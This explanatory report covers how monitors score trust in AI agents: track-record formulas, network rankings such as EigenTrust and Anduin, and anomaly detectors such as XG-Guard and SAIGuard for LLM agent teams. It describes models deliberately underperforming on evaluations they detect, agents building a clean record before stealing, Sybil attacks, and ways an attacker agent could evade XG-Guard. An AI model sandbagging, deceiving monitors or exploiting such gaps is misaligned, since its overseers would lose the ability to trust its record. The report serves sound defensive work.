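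Their results also suggest that a system without track records settles fewer cases and is right less often in the ones it settles. On a synthetic benchmark, the full program settled 58% of cases and was right in 69% of those. With every source's trust fixed at 0.5, as if they were all newcomers, it settled 33% and was right in 63% of those.

Shrinkage pulls each agent's average towards the group average, most strongly when the agent's record is short. One version is (r + km) / (n + k), where n is the number of jobs, m is the group average and k is the number of jobs the group average counts as. The table uses k = 10. The Beta score is the same formula with m = 0.5 and k = 2.

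Of the four rules, this one gives the newcomer the highest starting score, 0.85 instead of 0.5. If the group average were 95%, the rule would even put the busy agent last, with 0.92 compared with 0.95 for the newcomer and 0.96 for the specialist. That is reasonable, since only the busy agent has shown itself to be slightly below average.

A monitor can estimate k from data. The classical method, which *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) reviews for online experiments, gives an agent's own average a weight of τ² / (τ² + v), where τ² is how much true quality varies between agents in the group and v is the noise in this agent's average. If the agents are much alike, a short record gets little weight. A k of 10 suits a group whose true success rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and it gives the specialist's own four jobs a weight of 29%.

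The method assumes that all members come from one distribution, and the same paper warns that this assumption often fails in practice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), also about experiments, adds that shrinkage can underrate an option that really is far better than the rest. Both warnings apply to the specialist, because the average across a marketplace of general programmers may have little to do with its work.

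The last rule ranks each agent by the lowest success rate that is still plausible given its record. Miller recommends the lower end of the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927. If p̂ is the raw average and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the lower bound is:

[p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

A simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is misleading for short, perfect records. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), discussing agents that operate computers, notes that the interval's width falls to zero when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. It would imply that the specialist will certainly never fail.

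The Wilson bound strongly favours busy agents. For a perfect record of n jobs, it simplifies to n / (n + 3.84), which is the highest score an agent with n jobs can get. That maximum is 0.51 after four jobs and 0.72 after ten. An agent needs 35 straight successes to reach 0.9, compared with eight under the Beta formula. A short record therefore can't score high, no matter how good it is. It can still beat a long record of mediocre work, because an agent with 100 good jobs out of 200 has a lower bound of 0.43.

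*MARS Technical Report* (2026) uses the Wilson bound to keep configurations of a recommendation system from ranking highly based on only a few wins. *MiniRep* (2026), a study of debates between language models, includes a baseline called TrueSkill, which similarly favours agents with high estimated skill and low uncertainty.

Jlassi and colleagues recommend the Wilson bound for high-stakes decisions. If it were combined with their starting value of 0.5, an agent's first correct claim would lower its trust to 0.21, and it would need four correct claims in a row to get back above 0.5.

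The specialist can score 0.51 without any evidence against it. Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, calls the earlier proposal a "hack" and explains the low ranking by how bad each kind of mistake is. If ranking an agent too high is five times worse than ranking it too low, the best score is the value that the agent's true success rate has a one-in-six chance of falling below. With a uniform prior, the Beta curve gives 0.91 for the busy agent, 0.70 for the specialist and 0.17 for the newcomer. If both mistakes were equally bad, the scores would be 0.92, 0.87 and 0.50.

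This is a more honest way to be cautious than giving newcomers imaginary failures, because it keeps the evidence separate from the caution. A marketplace can also set the cost ratio to match the stakes of each job, which it can't do with a single lower-bound ranking.

### What a clean record proves

A monitor looking for harmful agents often has a record with no bad outcomes at all. If an agent causes harm on each task with probability q, it gets through n tasks cleanly with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

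q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the failure rate is 26% after 10 clean tasks and 3% after 100. For the specialist's four jobs, it is 53%, so the specialist's success rate could be as low as 47%. That is slightly worse than the Wilson figure, which is an approximation. When the number of clean tasks, n, is larger, the bound is roughly 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983 and calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 clean trials.

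Clean records are weakest as evidence about rare harms. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 test prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely helps distinguish the two.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable skills for robots, shows how luck can affect the results of a strict test. To pass, a skill needed at least 95 successes and no safety aborts in 100 test episodes. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would meet the no-abort requirement 37% of the time. Five sets of skills had enough successes but failed because of aborts. The researchers then tested four borderline cases on 300 more layouts each. All four succeeded 96–97% of the time, but their abort rates ranged from practically zero to 3–4%, so one of the original failures was probably due to bad luck.

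All these figures rest on the assumption that the tasks are independent and equally likely to fail. A monitor may learn little more from ten jobs on the same file for the same client than from one. The assumption also fails if the agent's underlying model changes.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show how dependence between steps can make a bound invalid. They study tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps, where a clean record means the agent failed every time. Suppose a hidden condition holds in 10% of attempts at the whole task. The agent succeeds at every step when it holds and fails at every step otherwise. If two steps were tested separately, the agent would succeed at each 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates suggests a 1% chance of completing both steps, but the real chance is 10%.

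The same record of failed tests can support very different conclusions. In one example, an agent fails ten tests at each of four steps, and the evaluators want to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only ten. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which the tests cannot check.

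A strategic agent can break that assumption on purpose. Suppose a thief does small jobs as well as an honest agent would and waits for a large job worth stealing from. A monitor that initially assigns a 1% probability to an agent being such a thief should still assign 1% after 1,000 clean small jobs, because an honest agent would have the same record. The formula would put the failure rate below 0.3%, which may well be right for small jobs but doesn't apply to the large one.

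People have long built up good ratings before attempting fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The sale fell through after the buyer became suspicious, but their ratings had shown no sign of fraud.

AI agents can create a similar problem if they recognise when they are being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model adopts one policy for the whole evaluation, more trials mostly measure that one decision again and add little evidence.

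A monitor has a better chance against an agent that keeps misbehaving. Cairn simulated agents that answered correctly for a set number of tasks and wrongly from then on. The system identified 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs. But those agents kept giving bad answers that others could report. An agent that only needed to steal once, on one large job, would be gone before its score changed.

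### What happens to a record during inactivity

Old evidence can become misleading, so many systems reduce its weight over time. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) points out that recent actions should count for more than old ones, but a longer track record should make an estimate more accurate. The paper concludes that a single number can't capture both effects.

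Jøsang and Ismail's original method multiplies all earlier evidence by a forgetting factor, between 0 and 1, each time new feedback arrives. An inactive agent therefore keeps its score. The factor also limits how much evidence any agent can build up. With a factor of 0.85, a perfect record never counts for more than about 6.7 successes, so even the score of an agent that never fails stays below 0.9.

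Newer systems tend to use the calendar instead, which does affect agents while they are idle. They differ in what they let fade.

In Johnson's design, both of the Beta distribution's parameters shrink at the same rate, so the score stays the same while the evidence behind it shrinks. The specialist would keep its 0.83 however long it sat idle, which seems fair. But the imaginary success and failure that every agent starts with fade too, so after a long gap the specialist's score rests on less evidence than a newcomer's. At the decay rate in Johnson's simulation, one failure after 300 idle rounds would take the specialist from 0.83 to 0.19, while a newcomer that fails its first job drops only to 0.33. Exempting that starting success and failure from the decay would avoid this.

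Jlassi and colleagues let an agent's score drift back to 0.5, with a half-life of 30 days. An agent at 0.83 that stops working falls to 0.67 after a month and 0.54 after three. The drift also raises low scores, so an agent at 0.1 climbs to 0.45 in three months by doing nothing. This gives it much of the benefit of whitewashing without having to change its name.

Cairn fades both the score and the confidence with a half-life of three days. That may suit online tools, which can break overnight, but it heavily penalizes agents that work infrequently. By default, Cairn doesn't recommend agents with a confidence below 0.3. An agent that gets one full-weight rating a week peaks at 0.29, so Cairn would never recommend it, however good its ratings. The specialist would look unrated again within weeks of each job, though a client who looked it up directly would at least see that the confidence was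 close to zero.

Known bad agents also benefit from Cairn's short memory. In the simulations, an agent that the system had flagged as harmful received little work while the evidence against it decayed. It then returned to the pool, did more harm and was flagged again.

How quickly a monitor should discount old evidence depends on how quickly agents change, which it often doesn't know. Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that forgetting at a fixed rate works poorly because behaviour changes at different speeds and times. For an agent that works twice a year, a monitor may do better to discount old evidence when something relevant changes, such as the underlying model or the owner, than as time passes.

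## How do scores passed through a network treat an agent with few links?

The formulas in the last section score an agent on its own record. A monitor that has never dealt with an agent can also ask others about it, and give more weight to the opinions of those it trusts. If those others also consult their own contacts, trust spreads along the links between agents that have dealt with each other. An agent that nobody in the network has dealt with receives no trust this way. Its score is either zero or a minimum that the system's designers give to everyone.

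The evidence on this question comes from theory, simulations and records of real payments on x402. Those records show which wallet paid which seller, but not whether an AI agent decided to make the payment.

### How EigenTrust spreads trust

Several ranking systems for AI agents build on EigenTrust, a method from 2003. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where some members passed off fake or infected files as genuine. It turns the members' opinions of each other into a single score for each member, in four steps:

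1. Each agent rates the agents it has dealt with. Agent i's rating of agent j, sᵢⱼ, is the number of good dealings minus the number of bad ones.
2. Each agent's ratings become shares that add up to 1, with negative ratings counted as zero: cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0). This stops an agent from gaining influence by giving its friends enormous ratings.
3. Each agent passes its current score on to others according to those shares, so agent j's new score is Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ. The calculation repeats until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members.
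4. In every round, a fixed fraction a of all trust goes to a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders. The full formula is tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + apⱼ, where pⱼ is agent j's share of the prior. Without this step, a group that rated only its own members could trap any trust that reached it.

Suppose a network has four honest agents, A, B, C and D. D is an isolate. It does good work for clients elsewhere, but its only dealing in this network was hiring A once.

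| Agent | Net good dealings | How it divides its trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 with B, 2 with C | 75% to B, 25% to C |
| B | 4 with A, 4 with C | 50% to A, 50% to C |
| C | 3 with A | 100% to A |
| D | 1 with A | 100% to A |

Everyone starts with a score of 0.25. In the first round without a prior, A receives half of B's score and all of C's and D's, which makes 0.625. B and C each end up with 0.1875. D drops to zero immediately, because nobody gives it a share. After enough rounds, the scores settle as follows:

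| Rule | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No prior | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Only A is pre-trusted (a = 0.2) | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Equal prior for all four (a = 0.2) | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

D's 0.05 comes entirely from its quarter of the prior (0.2 × 0.25), so its honesty has no effect on the result. If D had done three jobs for A and failed them all, the negative rating would count as zero and D would have the same scores. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that their shares don't distinguish a bad experience from no experience. The Beta formula does distinguish the two, giving 0.5 to an untested agent and 0.2 to one that has failed all three of its jobs.

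Hiring others doesn't help D either, because trust flows from the customer to the supplier. But if C hired D once and was happy with the work, D's score would rise from 0 to 0.04 with only A pre-trusted. The effect is large for one job because C has few other suppliers to share its trust with.

Kamvar and colleagues deliberately gave newcomers a score of zero so that a member with a bad reputation couldn't gain by rejoining under a new identity (whitewashing). Because members with a score of zero might never get the chance to earn a better one, they sent 10% of requests to those members. Honest newcomers have to share that 10% with known cheats, who also score zero. If 50 such members answer a request, each has a 0.2% chance of being chosen.

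### What a guaranteed positive score is worth

AgentRank-UC takes the other approach and gives every agent a positive score. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose it for ranking AI agents by two things: usage (how often other agents call on an agent) and competence (how well those calls turn out). The usage score of agent j is

xⱼ = α Σᵢ Pᵢⱼxᵢ + (1 − α)vⱼ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's calls that go to j, and vⱼ is j's share of the prior. This is EigenTrust's formula with α in place of 1 − a. The competence score has the same form, but it gives more weight to successful, high-quality calls and less to slow, expensive or risky ones. The final score is a weighted geometric mean of the two scores, rescaled so that all agents' scores add up to 1.

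Their cold-start theorem states that if every agent has a positive share of both priors, every agent has a positive final score. The sum in the formula can't be negative, so xⱼ is at least (1 − α)vⱼ, which is positive. The same holds for competence, so the final score, which is the geometric mean of the two, is also positive.

This is true but doesn't guarantee much. In a market of 1,000 agents with equal priors and α = 0.85 for both scores, an agent that nobody has called gets 0.00015 for both usage and competence, while the average agent gets 0.001. Its final score is at least 0.00015, and close to that if the most-used agents are also the most competent. An agent without links is therefore likely to get about 15% of the average score, however large the market is.

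Whether that brings in any work depends on how clients use the scores:

- If every client hires the top-ranked agent, or picks from the top ten, the agent never gets a job.
- If clients choose at random from the whole market in proportion to score, it gets about one job in 6,700.
- If it makes a shortlist with nine average agents and the client chooses in proportion to score, it gets about one job in 61.

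An agent with a score of zero can have a better chance of getting a job than one with a low positive score. If 100 of the 1,000 agents had a score of zero and all of them answered every request, EigenTrust's 10% rule would give each a 0.1% chance of each job. That is nearly seven times the chance an agent with AgentRank-UC's minimum score has when clients choose in proportion to score.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested newcomers in a simulation with 100 agents and three types of task. A highly competent agent joined partway through with no history. It rose in rank gradually with equal priors, and faster when the prior favoured newcomers. However, the simulated clients chose agents using both rank and a noisy estimate of competence, so they had some idea of how good the newcomer was before anyone hired it. Clients in a real market may have no such estimate, and the simulation doesn't show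 how the newcomer would have done without it.

### Scores for separate topics

*TrustFlow* gives each agent a list of numbers instead of one score, so an agent can rank highly for medical questions and poorly for legal ones. Trust passes between agents mainly on the topic of their dealings. If an agent has no incoming links, its scores come only from its own public content and from outside evidence such as its reputation on other platforms.

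This should suit the specialist from the marketplace example. If it has published good material on its rare payment system, a client searching for that system might find it even if nobody in the network has ever hired it, which isn't possible with a single overall score.

The test results reveal little about isolates, though, because they measure how often the top five results for ten search queries come from the right field, not where the four dormant agents ranked. Two malicious agents sent out 148 links and ranked only 39th and 42nd out of 50, which *TrustFlow* presents as evidence of resistance to attack, but eight honest agents ranked below both of them. The number of links affected accuracy more than the choice of formula did. Raising the average number of incoming links with readable content from 1.4 to 3.1 per agent raised accuracy from 68% to 78%.

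Another option is to carry over reputation from related topics. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) simulates this for five topics, including writing code and reviewing it for security. Honest agents that were new to a topic started with a score of 0.0146, compared with 0.0019 when each topic had its own EigenTrust calculation. This mainly helps agents with a verified record on another topic or money to deposit as security. The system detected 95% of attackers once it had verified evidence, but its false-positive rate was 55%, and the paper warns that these settings aren't ready for real use.

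### Anduin's ratings from real payments

EigenTrust and its successors need someone to report how each transaction went. Anduin, the system that Ramji and colleagues built for x402, uses only past payments. Their dataset covers 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million, that 162,882 buyers made to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains from 23 March to 26 August 2026.

The data form a graph with buyers on one side, providers on the other, and a link wherever a buyer has paid a provider. Anduin rates a new provider for a buyer only if other customers of the buyer's existing providers also pay it. The paper calls these customers co-users.

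The rating is a maximum flow. If each link is a pipe as wide as the amount paid, the flow is the most that could run from the buyer to the new provider. Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $4. One co-user has paid $8 to P and $8 to a new provider, Q. Another has paid $1 to each. The three versions of the rating treat this differently:

- The basic version gives Q a rating of 4, because only $4 can leave the buyer.
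- The summed version lets each co-user draw on the buyer's $4 separately. The first carries 4 and the second carries 1, so Q gets 5.
- The pooled version doubles the buyer's $4 to $8 because two co-users have paid Q, and lets them share it in any proportion. Q gets 8.

To test accuracy, Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June and checked them against the next 30 days. For each of the 813 buyers who paid an established provider for the first time in that month, they recorded whether Anduin had ranked that provider first. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to get a fake provider ranked first for all 813.

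| Method | Correct provider ranked first | Cost of attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total usage of each provider | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Total spending by co-users | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin, basic version | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, summed version | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Anduin, pooled version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Each buyer had 381 candidates on average, so a random pick would be right about 0.3% of the time. The pooled version is about as accurate as counting co-users and costs 23 times as much to fool. Its accuracy reached 23.6% when the researchers gave very large payments less weight.

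Ranking by total usage is inaccurate, and getting a fake provider into the top 25 costs only $310, even though this method looks safest in the table. Anduin is also cheap to fool if the attacker wants just one victim. Reaching first place for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost the attacker $291.

"Correct" here means that the buyer went on to pay the provider. The payment records don't show whether the service was any good.

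### Why fake identities gain so little

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many fake identities to boost a reputation. On x402, an operator can open hundreds of wallets and have them all pay its own provider. The operator keeps the money and loses only the transaction fees. This makes a score that adds up co-users' spending easy to fool, since one fake co-user can make a tiny payment to a real provider and a huge one to the operator's own provider.

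In all three versions of Anduin, a fake provider's rating can't exceed the amount the attacker has paid to providers it doesn't own. Every route from the buyer to the fake provider passes through a co-user. No honest buyer has paid the fake provider, so every co-user on these routes belongs to the attacker. To count as a co-user, each of the attacker's wallets must have paid one of the buyer's existing providers, and the attacker can't recover that money. An attacker who spends $1,000 this way can't push the rating above 1,000, however many wallets it opens.

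The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses, and that the fake provider has no honest customers. A provider that serves people well for a few months and then starts stealing has real customers and a real rating, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Also, much of x402 may not be real trade. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over the 280 days up to 23 June 2026. Of these, 21% went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. These payments aren't necessarily fraudulent, since a company may manage wallets for its customers, but they aren't evidence of independent demand. Ramji and colleagues removed self-payments from their data, but payments between linked wallets may remain.

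### The cost to honest isolates

Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer that has no payment history. A new provider stays unrated until a co-user pays it, and even then only buyers connected to that co-user see a rating. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list of approved providers.

The specialist could do excellent work and still have no rating. If its two clients buy nothing else on x402, no route leads to it from any other buyer, however much those clients have paid. By contrast, a mediocre provider gets a rating from a single one-cent sale if the customer also uses a popular service. Even with well-connected clients, the 90-day window means that the specialist, at two jobs a year, would be visible for at most half the year.

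Most buyers have too little activity for Anduin to be tested on them. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 (2.7%) made any payment in the following 30 days, and only 813 (0.6%) were in the accuracy test. Some of the buyers who made no payment may be disposable wallets from the kind of activity that Ling and colleagues describe, so the figures don't show that 97% of real customers left. But the 23% accuracy applies to a small and unusually active group.

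The test also leaves out the most isolated providers, because a provider counts as established only if at least two buyers have paid it. Just 3,649 providers met that condition. Even among the 813 buyers, 9% chose an established provider that Anduin could not reach. With a 15-day window, that share rose to 30%.

The links are also weak, because 51.1% of buyer–provider pairs have only one payment between them. A link's weight therefore often reflects the price of one purchase. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider gave better predictions than counting dollars, with 25.5% correct. But counting days would further lower the rating of a specialist that clients hire for one big job at a time.

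Ling and colleagues found similar sparseness among sellers. The 25,163 services advertised on Base send their income to only 811 addresses. Of these, 187 had never received a payment, and the rest had earned a median of $3.96 in total.

Better formulas can't fully solve this problem. An honest provider with no links and a fake one created this morning look identical in the graph, so any rule that uses only links has to give them the same score. A score of zero shuts out the honest provider, while a positive score lets an attacker collect it again with each new identity.

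The second case can be severe under AgentRank-UC with equal priors. If an operator adds 1,000 fake agents to a market of 1,000 real ones, and all the fakes call only one of the fakes, each fake gets a usage score of at least 0.000075 from the prior and passes on 85% of its score. The favoured fake ends up with about 0.064, more than 100 times the average.

The competence score is meant to limit this, since the fakes don't do good work. In Krishanamachari and Rajesh's simulation, a group of 5–10 colluding agents out of 100 received 11–12% of the total score, compared with 14–17% when only usage counted. But callers report how well each call went, so fake callers could also lie about competence. The proposed defences are random audits, larger priors for verified agents, and limited influence for new identities, though the last two again put unverified newcomers at a disadvantage.

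A monitor needs something other than links to tell an honest isolated agent from a fake one, such as a deposit, a credential, or endorsement by established agents. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* uses endorsement. Without such evidence, an honest newcomer to Anduin could only pay its way into the right neighbourhood, as an attacker does. Reaching first place for the largest buyer would cost it $291, the same amount an attacker would pay.

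### When low rank means no work

Rankings also affect the records they are based on. If clients hire high-ranked agents, those agents do more jobs, collect more evidence of their work and rank higher still. A low-ranked agent gets no jobs, so it can't show that its rank is wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "reputation capture" and warns that it can happen regardless of an agent's quality.

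Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network of 20 members, all of them honest. When everyone downloaded from the member with the highest score, one member was soon on course to handle nearly every request it could answer. This was a different member in each run, so its position was largely due to luck. When members instead chose in proportion to score, with 10% of requests reserved for those with a score of zero, the busiest member handled only 8% of requests. In their simulations, the two methods kept out fake files equally well.

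The closest study of AI agents, *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025), also uses a simulation. Clients in its job market choose agents on price and reputation, and each completed job updates the agent's reputation. When 100 agents acted at random, those with the best reputations got a disproportionate share of the work, especially when each agent could do many jobs at once. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 skills, each with its own reputation score. This is encouraging for specialists if the market tracks their skill separately.

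The same market has a way out of the loop that real markets may lack. An agent can train instead of working, including when its bids fail. It then takes a benchmark test that updates its public reputation, so it can improve its rank without any clients.

Chiu and colleagues also ran the market with language models, and reputation alone didn't decide who got the work. The most successful model had an average reputation of 3.34 out of 5 and took 15% of the market, while a simple bidding program with a reputation of 3.33 took 5%. The model won its jobs by bidding much lower prices. A newcomer might be able to do the same, if clients are willing to risk hiring an agent they don't know.

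No study appears to have measured this loop in a real market of AI agents. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a theoretical paper on reputation in such markets, lists how reputation, work and payments evolve together as a topic for future research with real data. Activity on x402 is highly concentrated, with Gini coefficients above 0.98 for both buyers and sellers. The loop would produce such concentration, but Ling and colleagues trace most of the activity to operators moving money among linked wallets, so it is poor evidence of how clients choose. A marketplace could test for the loop by moving randomly chosen newcomers up its rankings and tracking how much work they get afterwards. Researchers have run a similar experiment with human freelancers, giving randomly chosen ones their first job.

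## Do anomaly detectors flag quiet agents or overlook them?

Anomaly detectors can flag quiet agents or overlook them, depending on what a detector compares an agent with and how its designers handle missing data. An anomaly score doesn't depend on anyone hiring, paying or rating an agent, so it could in principle help with agents that network scores can't place because they have no connections. But a detector still needs some behaviour to measure and a baseline for what is normal.

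Detectors may compare an agent with its own past, with its peers, or with the agents it is linked to. The tests on AI agents in this section used mostly small laboratory teams of language-model agents. The evidence about having few links comes from networks of documents, reviews and people, and the rest of the section relies on theory and arithmetic.

### Comparison with an agent's own past

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, described earlier, works this way. A simple version of the design might record how many files an agent opens on each job and flag any job where the count is more than three standard deviations from the agent's average.

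If the numbers follow a bell curve and the detector has the true average and spread, it flags about 0.3% of an honest agent's jobs. In practice, the detector has to estimate both from the agent's record. The rate is then 0.4% with 100 past jobs, about 5% with five, and 12% with three, because a short record often makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

The designer can correct for this by widening the limits. To get back to 0.3% with five past jobs, the detector has to allow about 7.3 standard deviations in each direction. Honest agents then avoid most false flags, but a thief that opens far more files than usual can also get through. With so few past jobs, the designer therefore has to accept either more false flags or more missed deceivers.

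Measuring activity by the day would be worse for the specialist from the marketplace example. It does nothing on most days, so its median number of daily tool calls and its typical distance from that median are both zero. A detector that uses those two numbers would flag the specialist every time it did a job. On the days in between, the specialist would match its baseline, as would a harmful agent waiting for an opportunity.

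An agent that is harmful from the start is harder to catch this way, because the harm becomes part of its baseline. This is a bigger problem with short records, since one bad job would make up a quarter of the specialist's history but only 0.2% of the busy agent's.

### Comparison with peers

A monitor can compare a new agent with others that do similar work. Whether a quiet agent looks abnormal depends on how active the others are. In a group of busy agents, low activity may itself be an anomaly. On Moltbook, where most agents rarely post, a detector that measured only activity would classify an agent with three comments as typical, even if all three contained links to malware.

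Many peer comparisons use rates, such as the share of tool calls that fail. A short record can make these rates extreme by chance, so an honest quiet agent may stand out from its group.

Rare specialists also have few peers to be compared with. In a group of n agents, no agent can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the group average, because an extreme member pulls the average towards itself and widens the spread. For eight agents the limit is about 2.5, so a rule that flags agents beyond three standard deviations could never flag any of them. The rule can flag an agent only in a group of at least 11. The monitor could compare the specialist with a larger group of general programmers, but then the specialist's unusual tools might be enough to trigger a flag.

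### How XG-Guard scores a conversation

Graph detectors treat agents as nodes and their messages or transactions as links. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) present one such detector, XG-Guard, in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. It is designed for teams of language-model agents that solve a task by exchanging messages, where an attacker has compromised some agents by changing their instructions, planting false memories or misusing their tools. XG-Guard gives each agent an anomaly score, and the system cuts off the agents with the highest scores from the rest of the team.

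The calculation has five steps:

1. A small language model turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for each token (a word or part of a word) in the reply.
2. A graph neural network, a kind of model that combines information along links, mixes each agent's numbers with those of the agents that send it messages. It then adds the agent's own numbers back in, so that its neighbours don't drown it out.
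3. The average over all agents becomes the theme of the conversation. There is one theme for whole replies and one for tokens. Every agent counts equally, however much it wrote.
4. An agent's sentence score is the distance between its reply and the theme. Its token score is the average distance between its tokens and the token theme.
5. After putting both on a common scale, XG-Guard combines them as: final score = sentence score + c × token score. Here c is the covariance between the two sets of scores, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together and negative if they tend to disagree.

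The last step is there because a few suspicious words can distort the token theme itself and make honest agents look unusual. When this happens, a negative c reverses the token scores.

Pan and colleagues train the system only on conversations without attackers. It learns to place each agent close to the theme of its own conversation and far from the theme of another conversation picked at random. In effect, it learns to treat off-topic replies as a sign of an attack.

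The system could wrongly flag an honest agent that says little. A reply such as "Agreed." fits almost any conversation, so the training gives the system little reason to place it near the theme of this one. The average of the token scores is also noisier for short replies. Pan and colleagues found that punctuation marks sometimes received high anomaly scores, apparently because the language model mixes in meaning from nearby words. A full stop hardly affects the average for a 200-token reply, but it could be half the tokens in "Agreed."

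XG-Guard could flag a quiet honest agent and miss an attacker, as in this invented example. Suppose each reply's meaning is a single number. In a team of eight, four honest agents are at 0, three attackers are at 8, and a quiet honest agent that wrote only a few words is at −4. The theme is the average, 2.5. The four honest agents are 2.5 from the theme, the attackers are 5.5 from it, and the quiet agent is 6.5 from it. In the tests, XG-Guard always labelled the three highest scorers as attackers. Here that rule would remove the quiet agent and two attackers, and leave the third attacker in place.

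If the quiet agent had briefly repeated what the majority said, it would have scored 0 and would not have been excluded. An attacker could do the same until it was ready to act. An agent that writes nothing has no token score, because the formula divides by the number of tokens. Pan and colleagues didn't need a rule for silence because their setup has each agent reply.

### How well XG-Guard did

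The tests covered six combinations of attack and task. In three, attackers changed some agents' instructions while the team answered common-sense, general-knowledge or maths questions. Another used tool attacks, and the other two used false memories or records. Each combination ran with four communication patterns: a chain, a tree, a star and a random network. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than the best models available now.

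The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent. Guessing gives 50%. XG-Guard's AUC ranged from 87.1% to 99.6% and was above 90% in 22 of the 24 settings. BlindGuard, the strongest earlier method that doesn't need labelled examples of attacks, ranged from 56.0% to 94.2%.

Replacing the original method of combining sentence and token scores with a plain average lowered the AUC for tool attacks in a tree-shaped team from 99.6% to 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

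Good detection didn't always stop the attack. When the attack used false memories in a star-shaped team, the defence cut the attack success rate after three rounds from 26.0% to 0.7%. When it used changed instructions in a chain of agents answering common-sense questions, the defence cut that rate only from 43.0% to 21.7%.

The rule of always removing three agents also makes the results hard to apply elsewhere. If a team has exactly three attackers, the system removes one honest agent for every attacker it misses. If the team has no attackers, it removes three honest agents. A company using XG-Guard would need a threshold instead, and the AUC doesn't show how many false flags a particular threshold would produce.

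### SAIGuard and SentinelAgent

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks messages before delivery instead of checking agents. It adds each incoming message to a model of the team and estimates how the message's effects would spread over several rounds. A second network, trained on clean runs, then reconstructs the resulting state of each agent and of the whole team. The larger the reconstruction error, the more the message departs from normal communication.

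The threshold is the median error in clean runs plus 3 × 1.4826 × MAD, where MAD is the median distance of those errors from their median. The factor of 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve. Medians are useful here because a few extreme values hardly affect them.

SAIGuard sets its threshold from clean runs of the whole team, so it doesn't need a long record of the sender. An honest newcomer can pass if its message has ordinary effects. But SAIGuard's model of each agent includes its role, memory, tools and past interactions. If the clean runs contained only busy agents, an agent with an almost empty history might look unusual for that reason alone. SAIGuard would probably miss an agent that did harm by silently withholding a warning, because it would have no message to check.

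A false flag also does less harm with SAIGuard than with XG-Guard, because the agent stays in the team. SAIGuard blocks suspicious messages from outside the team. If it detects possible tampering in a message between two agents, it has the sender rewrite the message.

Shi and colleagues compared the two systems under the same conditions, using teams of eight agents with three attacks. The table gives averages over four types of attack and four communication patterns.

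| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.8% | 34.6% |
| XG-Guard | 80.1% | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | 89.8% | 5.4% |

The largest difference was in attacks on agents' memories, which succeeded 39.0% of the time against XG-Guard and 3.4% against SAIGuard. SAIGuard also had the lowest attack success rate in larger teams of 20, 50 and 80 agents.

A small pilot study helps explain why checking agents one at a time can fail. After an attack on one member of a six-agent team, no agent's state differed from a clean run by more than 3%, but the team's combined state differed by 52%. A harmful agent may therefore need only one message to do damage, and that message may not look unusual by itself.

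*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the monitor. The monitor follows a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose links are messages and tool calls. It then checks whether each agent's actions fit its declared role and permissions, and looks for risky chains of actions across several agents.

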